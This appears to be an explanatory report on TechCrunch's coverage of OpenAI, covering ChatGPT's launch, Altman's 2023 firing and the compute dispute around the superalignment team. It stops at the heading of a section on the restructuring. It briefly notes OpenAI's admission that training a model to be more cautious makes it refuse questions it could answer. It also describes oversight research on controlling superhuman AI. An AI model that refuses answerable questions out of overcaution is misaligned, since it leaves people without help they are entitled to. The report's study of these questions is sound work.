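# TechCrunch's coverage of OpenAI, from ChatGPT to the 2023 board crisis and restructuring

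## What is TechCrunch, and how did it report the arrival of ChatGPT?

TechCrunch is an American news site about technology companies, especially startups. Michael Arrington and Keith Teare, partners in a venture firm called Archimedes Ventures, launched it in June 2005. It is based in San Francisco, as is OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. TechCrunch has covered the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the board's firing of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and his return days later, the departures of safety researchers in May 2024, and the change of legal structure that OpenAI completed in October 2025. OpenAI was a private company throughout, so outsiders learned about it mostly from its own announcements and from reporters.

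### Readers, owners and the quarrel of 2011

TechCrunch focuses on news and analysis for technology investors and startup founders, according to Axios' *Yahoo sells TechCrunch to investment firm Regent* (2025). From 2007 to 2015 it also ran Crunchbase, a database of startup funding. Its best-known sideline is Disrupt, a conference it has held since 2010, where startups compete before judges for a $100,000 prize. Past contestants include Dropbox.

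AOL bought TechCrunch in 2010 for about $25 million. Verizon took over AOL in 2015, and in 2021 sold AOL, Yahoo and TechCrunch to the private equity firm Apollo, which ran them under the Yahoo name. In 2024, Axios reports, TechCrunch laid off a handful of staff and closed its paid subscription, TechCrunch+. In March 2025 Yahoo sold the site to Regent, a Los Angeles investment firm that had just bought the publisher of PCWorld. In a statement quoted in TheWrap's *Yahoo Sells TechCrunch to Regent*, Regent praised the site as the leading publisher on startups. *Yahoo sells TechCrunch for undisclosed amount* (Roush, 2025) notes that Yahoo kept a small stake. Yahoo, under Apollo, therefore owned TechCrunch when ChatGPT came out, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and when the safety researchers left, and Regent owned it by the time of the restructuring.

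The biggest dispute over TechCrunch's independence came in September 2011, when AOL owned the site. Arrington, who was still the editor, had started a venture fund, CrunchFund, to invest in the same technology companies that TechCrunch covered, as Coddington (2011) noted in *This Week in Review*. One of its investors, the LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman, explained its appeal in remarks reproduced in Xconomy's *TechCrunch and CrunchFund* (2011). He said that entrepreneurs all over the world saw TechCrunch as the place to announce themselves, so the fund would see deals it would otherwise miss. AOL barred reporters at its media sites from investing in companies they covered, but it made an exception for Arrington and, Xconomy adds, was the main backer of the $20 million fund.

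David Carr, the media critic of The New York Times, listed favourable TechCrunch pieces about companies Arrington had invested in, and called the arrangement "almost comically over the line". TechCrunch's writers replied that the critics had imagined an editorial chain of command that the site did not have. The commentator in Time trusted the coverage but still thought the fund looked improper by any standard. Arrington left within two weeks of the news but kept the fund. AFP's *New TechCrunch editor named after founder flap* (2011) quotes him saying that AOL would remain a partner in it.

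TechCrunch also published criticism of its owner during the quarrel. AOL's chief executive, Tim Armstrong, had defended the exception by telling The New York Times that TechCrunch had different standards from AOL's other properties. Paul Carr, a TechCrunch writer (no relation to David), replied on the site with a profanity-laden attack on Armstrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TechCrunch writer takes on AOL chief Tim Armstrong* (2011). Carr also worried that investors would gain influence over how TechCrunch covered the companies they had backed, in remarks reprinted in Roush's *Ethics and reporting on tech companies* (2011).

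Attacking an owner is different from attacking sources, because reporters need founders to take their calls and so have a reason to be gentle with them. But investors also read TechCrunch, and a site that only passes on good news about companies looking for money is of little use to them. Reporters can also get information about a company from its rivals and employees, especially those who have just quit. And founders who refuse to speak to the site lose publicity they want. Whether the need for access actually led to soft coverage has to be checked story by story.

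There is no evidence that an owner, an investor or a conference guest influenced any TechCrunch story about OpenAI. Hoffman invested in CrunchFund, the fund started by TechCrunch's founder, Arrington, and in 2015 he was also among the people who pledged money to OpenAI. But Arrington had left TechCrunch four years before OpenAI existed.

### OpenAI before the chatbot

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Google had bought the London laboratory DeepMind the year before for $500 million. In the Fortune article *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*, Bove (2023) describes OpenAI as a response to that purchase, with a mission of spreading the benefits of advanced AI widely. Its early backers included Altman, Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. Carpenter (2022), in another Fortune article, *OpenAI's ChatGPT could start a search engine revolution*,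 puts the launch funding at $1 billion, but that was the amount pledged. The nonprofit had received $133 million by 2021, according to its tax filings.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company, in which investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in and the nonprofit's board held control. OpenAI wanted to attract venture capital and pay staff in equity, as competing AI companies did, while keeping a legal duty to the nonprofit's charter. The rules barred a majority of the board from having a financial stake in the company. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and another $2 billion through 2022, for a non-voting minority stake. On 23 January 2023 Microsoft announced a further $10 billion over several years, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $29 billion.

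So the board of a charity could dismiss the chief executive of one of the most valuable startups in the world, as it did in November 2023, and the company's largest investor had no vote. This was easy to overlook in early 2023. Bove, drawing on deal documents that colleagues at Fortune had seen, wrote that Altman's team would effectively have to hand control to Microsoft until Microsoft had recovered more than its capital. That may be a fair description of where the profits would go, but it is a poor guide to who could dismiss the chief executive.

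### How to check a news story about a private company

How readers can check a story depends on where the reporter got it. A relay report passes on a company statement, a court filing or another outlet's reporting, and anyone can check it against the original. Each entry in a running list of ChatGPT releases is a relay report, about as reliable as the announcement behind it. An own-source report rests on people or documents that the outlet itself reached. Readers can't question an anonymous source, so they usually have to wait for other evidence, perhaps documents released in a lawsuit or a second newsroom's reporting from different people. A second newsroom that only repeats the first one's story adds no evidence. Commentary can be judged by whether its facts were right at the time and whether its predictions came true.

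All of these involve framing, the choice of headline, labels and emphasis that shapes how readers interpret the facts. A relay report can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead through its headline.

This report assesses TechCrunch's coverage from headlines and other publications' accounts of its articles, not from the full articles. A headline is decent evidence of framing, and a quotation is good evidence of what a writer said, but neither can show that an article left out a caveat.

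TechCrunch's coverage of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, is a baseline for its coverage of ChatGPT. In June 2020, OpenAI first let outside developers call GPT-3 from their own software through an API, the interface through which one program uses another. TechCrunch announced the product under the headline "OpenAI makes an all-purpose API for its text-based AI capabilities", with no claim about what it meant for the world. TechCrunch also reported less favorable news about GPT-3, that its training text included copyrighted material from the BBC and The New York Times.

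### The first week of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a modest announcement, which presented it as a free "research preview" to collect feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). OpenAI built it from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and OpenAI tuned the model to imitate them. Trainers then ranked alternative answers from the model. OpenAI used those rankings to build a reward model, which scores answers, and adjusted the chatbot over several rounds to get higher scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

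In the same announcement, OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT sometimes gave "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and explained why this would be hard to fix. The reinforcement learning stage has no source of truth for the model to learn from. If developers train the model to be more cautious, it refuses questions it could have answered correctly. Training it to imitate people doesn't solve the problem either, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows, and human trainers write from their own knowledge. OpenAI also conceded that the chatbot would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias, and that its filter would miss some unsafe content. It invited users to report bad outputs, with up to $500 in credits as a prize. The announcement did not mention search engines or Google.

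A journalist could report ChatGPT's release as a new product, an update to an existing family of models, or a turning point. VentureBeat (2022) leaned toward the model update. It covered ChatGPT alongside text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI had announced that Monday, and discussed both in the context of rumours about GPT-4 at a research conference in New Orleans.

TechCrunch's best-documented contribution that week was a commentary that treated ChatGPT as a turning point. On Friday 2 December, the site's US managing editor, Darrell Etherington, wrote about the prospect of a chatbot replacing a search engine. He granted that the idea was not new, but called ChatGPT "the closest approximation yet to how that would actually work" and concluded that "it should have Google scared". The passage survives in Fortune, where Carpenter quoted it the following Monday and partly disagreed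 with it.

Carpenter had no doubt that ChatGPT was important. More than a million people had tried it, OpenAI had stopped taking new sign-ups, and Altman was calling the running costs "eye-watering". Alphabet, Google's parent, had earned $149 billion the year before from search and its other web properties, so even a modest threat would matter. Carpenter still thought talk of replacing Google was premature, because Google gives users links to judge for themselves, whereas a chatbot gives the answer itself and is blamed when the answer is wrong. OpenAI's list of limitations supports this reasoning. He quoted an AI researcher, Delip Rao, who argued that people use a search tool less and less once it has failed them on something critical. Alphabet also had its own language models, plenty of money, and little to gain by rushing out something unreliable.

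Etherington said that Google should worry and Carpenter said that it was too soon to talk of replacement, but both can be true. I think their real disagreement was over how much the errors would put people off.

ChatGPT's errors put off fewer people than you would expect from Carpenter's argument. It reached 100 million monthly users within two months, and by October 2026 it was the fifth-most-visited website in the world. But the first version could not search the web. OpenAI rolled out a proper search feature only in late 2024, so the "fully fleshed out system" Etherington had in mind was about two years away when he wrote.

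The quoted sentence does not mention false answers or misuse, but that is not enough to conclude that the rest of the column, or TechCrunch's news stories that week, ignored them.

### Altman's interview in January 2023

Six weeks after the launch, Altman gave an interview that other outlets quoted. It ran under the name of StrictlyVC, a publication about venture capital. The podcast page for *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on ChatGPT and Our Future with AI* lists the interviewer, Connie Loizos, as StrictlyVC's editor in chief. She was editor in chief of TechCrunch by March 2025, but the interview was not published as TechCrunch's.

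Bove's Fortune article reports Altman's most famous lines, from a venture capital event in San Francisco on 12 January. Altman said that the good case for AI was so good that describing it made you sound crazy, and that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us". Fortune names neither the host nor the interviewer, so the match with Loizos's interview is an inference from the subject and timing, though a fairly safe one. According to Tech Monitor, Altman also said that month that people expecting wonders from GPT-4 were "begging to be disappointed", and that OpenAI would release the model only once it was confident of doing so safely.

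A recorded interview with a named person is among the easiest kinds of original reporting to check, because anyone can listen to it. The recording confirms what Altman said at the San Francisco event, but not whether OpenAI would be as careful as he promised. Microsoft announced its $10 billion investment eleven days later.

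## How did TechCrunch explain Altman's firing, and what did later evidence show?

On Friday 17 November 2023, around noon in California, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on a video call. OpenAI (2023) announced on its website that the board had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the firing about a minute before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he quit within hours. That left four directors: OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

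Murati and other executives spent the weekend trying to get Altman back. On Sunday the board instead hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as the second interim chief. On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team at Microsoft, though he admitted on television that neither had signed yet. The same day, in a letter that 745 of the 770 employees signed, OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced a deal, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. D'Angelo stayed on the new board, joined by the economist Larry Summers and by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, who became chair. Altman and Brockman did not get their board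 seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation.

### TechCrunch's first day

TechCrunch published a news report on Altman's firing and a commentary by its writer Devin Coldewey, headlined "WTF is going on at OpenAI? We have theories". OpenAI had announced the firing in its own post, so the first news reports relayed that announcement.

Many other people were also guessing at the reason for the firing. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023), a first-day Fortune report, described widespread speculation on X and relayed leads from other journalists. Eric Newcomer, a startup newsletter writer, said that "theories abound" and that everyone wanted to know how much money OpenAI was burning. Semafor's Reed Albergotti reported that Altman had been raising a separate venture fund, but said it was unclear whether this was connected to the firing. Kara Swisher, a veteran technology journalist,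 had heard that the company's profit and nonprofit camps had fallen out. By Saturday, Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), also at Fortune, were calling a version of Swisher's explanation the leading theory.

Coldewey's "We have theories" headline didn't explain why Altman was fired, but it made clear that the writer didn't know, and it didn't take a side. Bloomberg's headline, by contrast, was "Silicon Valley Boardroom Coup Leads to Ouster of an AI Champion". Nearly two weeks later, *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), a recap in the journalism review CJR, still called the firing "a surprise coup". A coup is normally an illegitimate seizure of power, but OpenAI's board had the legal authority to dismiss its chief executive.

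Still, labelling guesses as guesses doesn't make them harmless. The board had just accused Altman of a lack of candour without saying what it concerned, so any list of things he might have hidden is a list of possible offences, and readers may remember the offence and forget the "might". A list is also hard to get wrong. If a writer offers half a dozen explanations without saying how likely each one is, one of them will probably resemble the truth, and the writer deserves little credit for it. It would be more useful for the writer to say which explanation looked most likely and what evidence would rule each one out. The headline alone can't show whether Coldewey did this.

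Coldewey's theories do not appear in Fortune's reports or in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a blog post that collected the week's journalism as it was published. The explanations tested below came from other journalists and from insiders, so whether they were right should not count for or against TechCrunch.

### Was it money, safety, commerce or candour?

Newcomer's question about money got a partial answer within a day. On Saturday Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the firing was not a response to "malfeasance or anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. Axios obtained the memo, and Oreskovic (2023) quoted it in *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*. Lightcap was not a neutral source, since he was one of the executives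 pressing for a new board that weekend.

Better evidence came in March 2024 from WilmerHale, the law firm that the new board had hired to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. According to OpenAI's published summary, the old board had not acted out of concern about the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. This contradicts the idea that Altman was fired because of financial trouble. Separately, in February 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission was reportedly looking into whether investors had always received accurate information.

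The role of safety concerns is harder to judge. On the Friday of the firing, The Information, a subscription news site, reported that the ouster followed arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough. On 22 November, Reuters cited two people who said that staff researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery that they thought could threaten humanity. The Verge then published a denial from one person, who said that the board had received no such letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. WilmerHale also found that the firing did not stem from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. This evidence weakens the Reuters story as an explanation of the firing, but it remains unclear whether anyone sent a letter.

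But safety could have mattered in another way. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, gives an example. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

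A director who found this out would have had reason to doubt the next thing Altman told her, even if she didn't think GPT-4 was dangerous. So WilmerHale and Toner could both be right: the board did not act because of a product-safety concern, and Altman had misled Toner about safety, among other subjects.

The directors' remarks at the time give some support to Swisher's explanation, a clash between profit and mission. Sutskever told staff on the Friday that the board was doing its duty to the nonprofit's mission. Over the weekend executives warned the directors that the company might collapse, and Toner replied, according to The Wall Street Journal, "That would actually be consistent with the mission." Both remarks defended a decision already made, so they are weaker evidence of what prompted it. Swisher's sources also said that Altman had pushed too far and too fast at a developer conference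 that month, where he introduced a store for customised chatbots. WilmerHale's finding about the pace of development counts against the simple version of this explanation. It is still unclear how far the commercial push had damaged relations with the board before the firing.

There is good evidence that Altman's outside projects caused friction, but much less that any one of them led the board to fire him. Bloomberg reported that, besides the venture fund, he had been seeking tens of billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for an AI chip company. Sutskever and his allies objected that he was trading on OpenAI's name. Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and she cited this as another example of him withholding information.

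That leaves the explanation in the board's own post. Newcomer reported within days that some directors felt unable to oversee the company because they couldn't believe what Altman told them. WilmerHale concluded that the post had "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". Toner gave examples that the post had lacked, and Fortune (2024) reported her saying, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She said the board took so long to act because Altman had an innocuous-sounding explanation for each episode. He could have had one for ChatGPT, since OpenAI had released it as a modest research preview. But directors who oversee a company for the public's benefit would reasonably expect to hear about a public release beforehand.

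Toner also had a personal quarrel with Altman, who had tried to push her off the board because he thought a research paper she had co-written criticised OpenAI. *OpenAI Leaks Confirm the Story*, a blog post reviewing later reporting in The New York Times, Time, The Washington Post and Business Insider, treats his use of deception in the attempt as confirmed. The quarrel gives Toner a motive to speak against him, but the deception, if it happened, is also an example of the behaviour she described.

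In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that Sutskever and others had compiled about 70 pages of internal messages, documents and photos at the board's request. The dossier accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying to managers and directors, particularly about safety. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the reporters' description of memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who left to co-found the rival company Anthropic, as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI #16* that Sutskever was afraid enough of Altman to send his pages as disappearing messages.

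Sutskever assembled the dossier before the board fired Altman, so the directors did not invent the complaint about honesty afterwards to excuse a botched dismissal. But he chose the material to make a case against Altman, and the dossier can't show how Altman would have answered each item. Together with Toner's account and WilmerHale's finding, it supports the view that the board's real reason was lost trust, though whether Altman deserved that distrust is disputed.

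### Altman's side and the unpublished review

Altman's strongest argument is about how the board fired him. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without letting him address their concerns. They had not expected the firing to destabilise the company. The firm also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

That phrase is narrower than the acquittal it resembles. In the same sentence, WilmerHale found that the board had acted within its "broad discretion". Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported both findings. Together, they mean that the board was free to fire Altman or keep him, but they don't establish that he had been candid.

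The employees' letter is better evidence that the staff supported Altman than that he had behaved well. About 97% of them signed it, which is rare support for a chief executive. But they also had money at stake, because the crisis threatened a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Toner later said that many had feared retaliation if they didn't back him.

The board had told staff very little. According to Business Insider, Sutskever gave them two explanations that he had supposedly received from the board. One was that Altman had given two people the same project, and the other was that he had told two directors different things about a colleague. The staff were understandably unimpressed. Sutskever's apology did not settle the matter either, because he expressed regret for taking part in the board's actions but did not say the accusations were false.

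OpenAI released only the summary of WilmerHale's work, although many employees and executives had expected a written report, according to The New Yorker. Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, selected the lawyers and oversaw the review, as Taylor said in a December 2023 OpenAI update. Altman later recalled that new directors had heard the details in oral briefings, but a person involved disputed this.

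Outsiders have the company's account of what its lawyers found. That account is more than public relations, since it includes the finding that the old board had accurately described its reasons for firing Altman. But outsiders can't see how the lawyers weighed Sutskever's dossier, or what standard they had in mind when they wrote that Altman's conduct did not "mandate" removal.

### Who broke the news that week?

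OpenAI itself announced Altman's firing and return, so neither was a scoop. Most of what the public learned in between came from a few outlets. Besides the Lightcap memo, Oreskovic credits The Verge with the report that the board had agreed in principle to resign, Forbes with the investors' plan to threaten lawsuits, and The New York Times with Altman's pitch for a new company. He also credits The Information with reporting a staff memo that said OpenAI was "optimistic" about Altman's return, and Bloomberg with reporting Sunday's talks at the company's headquarters. His list ends that Sunday. The blog post *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* continues through the week and adds The Verge's report of Shear's appointment and Wired's report of the employee letter, which then had more than 600 signatures. A team at The Information won a business-journalism award for its coverage of OpenAI that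 year.

TechCrunch does not appear in Oreskovic's list or in the blog's entries from 17 to 22 November, which is reasonable evidence that it did not break the biggest developments. Its absence doesn't show that it only followed other outlets' reporting, because the Fortune editor and the blogger could both have missed a smaller exclusive, and other outlets credit a story only when they need to repeat it.

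Scoops were also slanted toward Altman, because most of the people willing to talk wanted him back. The Verge attributed its report that the board had agreed to resign to "a source close to Altman". The New Yorker later reported that Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb and an ally of Altman, had sent a journalist negative information about the board. The directors said almost nothing in public. Newcomer warned at the time that anyone following the news would think Altman's return was settled, but the board hired Shear that Sunday night.

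## Was TechCrunch right that OpenAI starved its superalignment team?

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Both left OpenAI in the week of 13 May 2024, although Sutskever, who had helped to fire Altman, had not gone back to work there after Altman's return six months earlier. In a farewell post quoted by Fortune (2024), Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI as smart as any person) "that is both safe and beneficial", but Leike sounded much less confident when he resigned.

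On Friday 17 May, Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI. He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute, the computing capacity needed to train, run and study AI models. The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team.

TechCrunch followed on Saturday 18 May with "OpenAI created a team to control 'superintelligent' AI — then let it wither, source says". According to other sites' retellings, the source said OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its compute but often denied requests for even a fraction of that. The Blaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe* attributes to TechCrunch the stronger claim that the promised compute "never manifested". That claim is stronger because a team whose requests are often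 denied may still get some compute.

### Why the team needed so much compute

OpenAI trained ChatGPT using people's ratings of its answers, a method that works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) predicted that people would lose this ability once AI systems became much smarter than them. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve this problem. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human expert, check that it was trustworthy, and then use many copies of it to work out how to align the smarter systems.

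Leike explained one of the team's methods to the podcast host Rob Wiblin. If an AI assistant points out a bug in a complicated program, a person can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it. Developers can give the assistant more compute to get better criticism, and so better ratings to train on. In another interview, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), he said the aim was to "turn compute into alignment".

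A shortage of compute would have hurt the superalignment team more than a shortage of people. The team had about 20 members in July 2023, and Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of that year. About 25 remained when OpenAI broke it up.

### One anonymous source, then six

TechCrunch based its story on one anonymous source and said so in the headline. Leike had already said publicly that the team was short of compute, but in the widely quoted parts of his thread he didn't say that managers had refused requests or that OpenAI had broken a promise. On 18 May, TechCrunch's source was the only one readers had for those more serious claims.

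Three days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune report, cited about six people familiar with the team's work. They said the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budgets. According to Kahn's sources, OpenAI routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

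Fortune's six sources are stronger evidence than TechCrunch's one, but the two reports were not fully independent. TechCrunch's source may have been one of Kahn's six. All of them knew the same small team, had probably discussed its troubles with each other, and could have read Leike's thread before they spoke to a reporter. Still, Kahn had details that went well beyond the thread, including the names of executives who could have denied them. His sources also disagreed about when the trouble started, which would have been unlikely if they were repeating an agreed story. Five said access to compute got worse after the fight over Altman's firing in November 2023, while one said the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

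They also had good reasons to stay anonymous. Kahn reports that they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. In its exit agreements, OpenAI threatened to take back that equity from former employees who criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, was embarrassed by it and would fix it. He also said OpenAI had never used it.

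In September 2024 a former OpenAI researcher gave a similar account under his own name. Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed". According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware.

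All this makes it very likely that OpenAI refused many of the team's requests, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI treated the team worse than others. Chips were scarce, so other groups must have had requests refused too, and none of these accounts compares the refusal rates. The comparison matters less for judging whether OpenAI kept its promise, since it had publicly promised compute for this work in particular.

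### Twenty percent of what?

In its July 2023 announcement, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" for work on aligning superintelligence, to be used within four years. Leike told Filan that the compute "secured to date" included everything the company had access to at the time plus everything it had on order. When Filan asked whether OpenAI would keep the same proportion as it bought more, Leike said it depended on how things went.

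According to The Blaze, TechCrunch described the promise as 20% of the company's compute, which overstates it if readers include later purchases. Kahn's opening description, 20% of the "then-available" computing resources, is closer but slightly understates the promise because it leaves out the chips OpenAI had on order.

Many others blurred the promise as TechCrunch did. In 2023 the South China Morning Post wrote of compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could easily include future purchases. Wiblin, whose guest was the team's co-leader, introduced the pledge as more than 20% of OpenAI's computational resources. A 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz asked what OpenAI was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research. Altman himself left out "secured to date" when he restated the pledge on X in August 2024 (reproduced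 by NDTV, 2024).

It also matters how OpenAI meant to spread the compute over time. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until a large final instalment. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and 400 later.

| Reading of the pledge | Units a year | Share of the later total |
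|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has | 80 | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 5% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, split over four years | 5 | 1.25% |

Under the most generous reading of OpenAI's pledge, the team was owed 16 times as much compute as under the least generous one. The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% would be a flagrant breach of the pledge on the most generous reading, but might satisfy it on the least generous.

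Refusing a request does not by itself break the pledge on any of these readings, because they all depend on the total compute OpenAI provided. Kahn's sources addressed that total. If they were right, and if the compute was meant for the team, OpenAI was breaking the pledge on the first two readings by May 2024. But if OpenAI could provide most of the compute near the end, it had until July 2027, so nobody could have shown a breach after ten months.

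OpenAI's main defence was that the compute had never been only for the team. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to the senators at the end of July 2024, as NDTV reported. He said that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company, and that OpenAI was still upholding it. The first claim has more support than OpenAI's critics tend to admit. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI said it expected "many teams to contribute". Leike, who had no quarrel with the company at the time, told Wiblin that summer that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team".

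But Kwon's letter also widened the purpose of the pledge from aligning superintelligence to safety in general. The original announcement had described the new effort as additional to OpenAI's work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT. If OpenAI counted that existing work towards the 20%, it could meet the pledge without devoting any extra compute to superintelligence. Under the original wording, the defence works only if other teams used a lot of compute on controlling systems far smarter than people. The letter's passage on compute gave no figure for how much anyone had used.

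### Did OpenAI "let it wither"?

Requests can fail for many reasons, whereas "let it wither" implies that OpenAI's leaders watched the team decline and chose not to help. Senior executives certainly decided to refuse the requests, but it is less clear whether those decisions were bad or were intended to weaken the team.

Leike had given one possible reason for the refusals. In 2023 he told Wiblin that none of the team's existing methods was ready to run at scale, and he told Filan that the team still had to work out how to spend its compute wisely. An executive with too few chips might reasonably turn down an experiment that wasn't ready. The team did manage some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas. Leike had also been confident that OpenAI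 would provide more compute for a good plan. He told Wiblin that if the team only had to "go around asking for more GPUs", the chips used for AI, "we've mostly won", but less than a year later he was complaining that he couldn't get enough of them.

The team may instead have lost out because nobody powerful was arguing for it, without anyone deciding to shut it down. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over compute, and that he had no part in directing the team after November 2023. OpenAI's leaders still had six months to give it another sponsor.

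"Wither" also suggests that the team was once healthy. It had slightly more people at the end than at the start, and if Kahn's dissenting source was right, OpenAI never gave it enough compute. That would arguably be worse than letting a healthy team decline.

OpenAI's leaders did not dispute the shortage in the replies that reporters quoted. Altman wrote that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do". He and Brockman then defended OpenAI's willingness to delay releases over safety concerns in a longer post. According to Kahn, they put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work for future ones. That choice of priorities fits TechCrunch's headline better than an accidental shortage would. Fortune (2024) later reported that staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, the model OpenAI launched that same week in May. This supports Leike's complaint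 about products, but it does not show how the company divided up its chips.

Other journalists framed the end of the team differently. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) was harsher than TechCrunch's headline, and said that OpenAI looked more and more like "an impatient Silicon Valley startup". It also reported the company's explanation that it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research groups, a change that had begun "weeks ago". Google and Meta had given similar reasons for dispersing safety staff. Holmes's article in The Information, *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more favourable, though it agreed that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

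OpenAI had successfully spread alignment work across teams before. Leike told Filan that the work his old alignment team did on current models had moved to many other teams, and that probably more than a hundred people were now doing it. But that work made ChatGPT a better product, so product teams had a reason to support it. They have no such reason to support research on AI systems that don't exist yet. A separate team with its own compute was a way around this problem, provided that it got the compute.

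### OpenAI's safety teams after May 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that departures had cut the number of staff focused on the long-term risks of AI from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024, through "people sort of individually giving up". This is one critic's estimate, and Kokotajlo had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders. The departures suggest that the unhappiness went well beyond Sutskever and Leike. But some people may have left because the superalignment team was broken up, so the departures are poor evidence of how much compute the team had before then.

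That October OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team and moved the staff to other teams, as Fortune reported. It had created a seven-person mission alignment team only a month earlier, and later broke that up too, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. (The columnist discloses having a boyfriend who works at OpenAI's rival Anthropic.) The mission alignment team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. It wasn't a successor to the superalignment team, so its end is almost no evidence of whether anyone was still working on superintelligence. A remark in The New Yorker's 2026 investigation is more relevant. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." The answer fits badly with a company spending a large share of its compute on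 the problem, though one representative's remark can't establish what researchers were doing.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report for The Next Web without first asking OpenAI for comment. A day later the site added a denial from OpenAI, which said that the team still existed and that its research leaders all reported to the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story. Both sides agreed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risks. Much of the dispute was therefore about whether this meant the team had been disbanded.

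In its reorganisations from 2024 to 2026, OpenAI repeatedly chose to spread specialist safety staff among its other teams. This makes it harder to believe that the end of the superalignment team was a one-off response to two resignations. But the reorganisations don't show whether OpenAI denied the team compute, since a company can do either without the other. Outsiders would need OpenAI's compute records from July 2023 onwards to find out whether it kept its promise.

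## How did TechCrunch report the for-profit restructuring, and what came of it?

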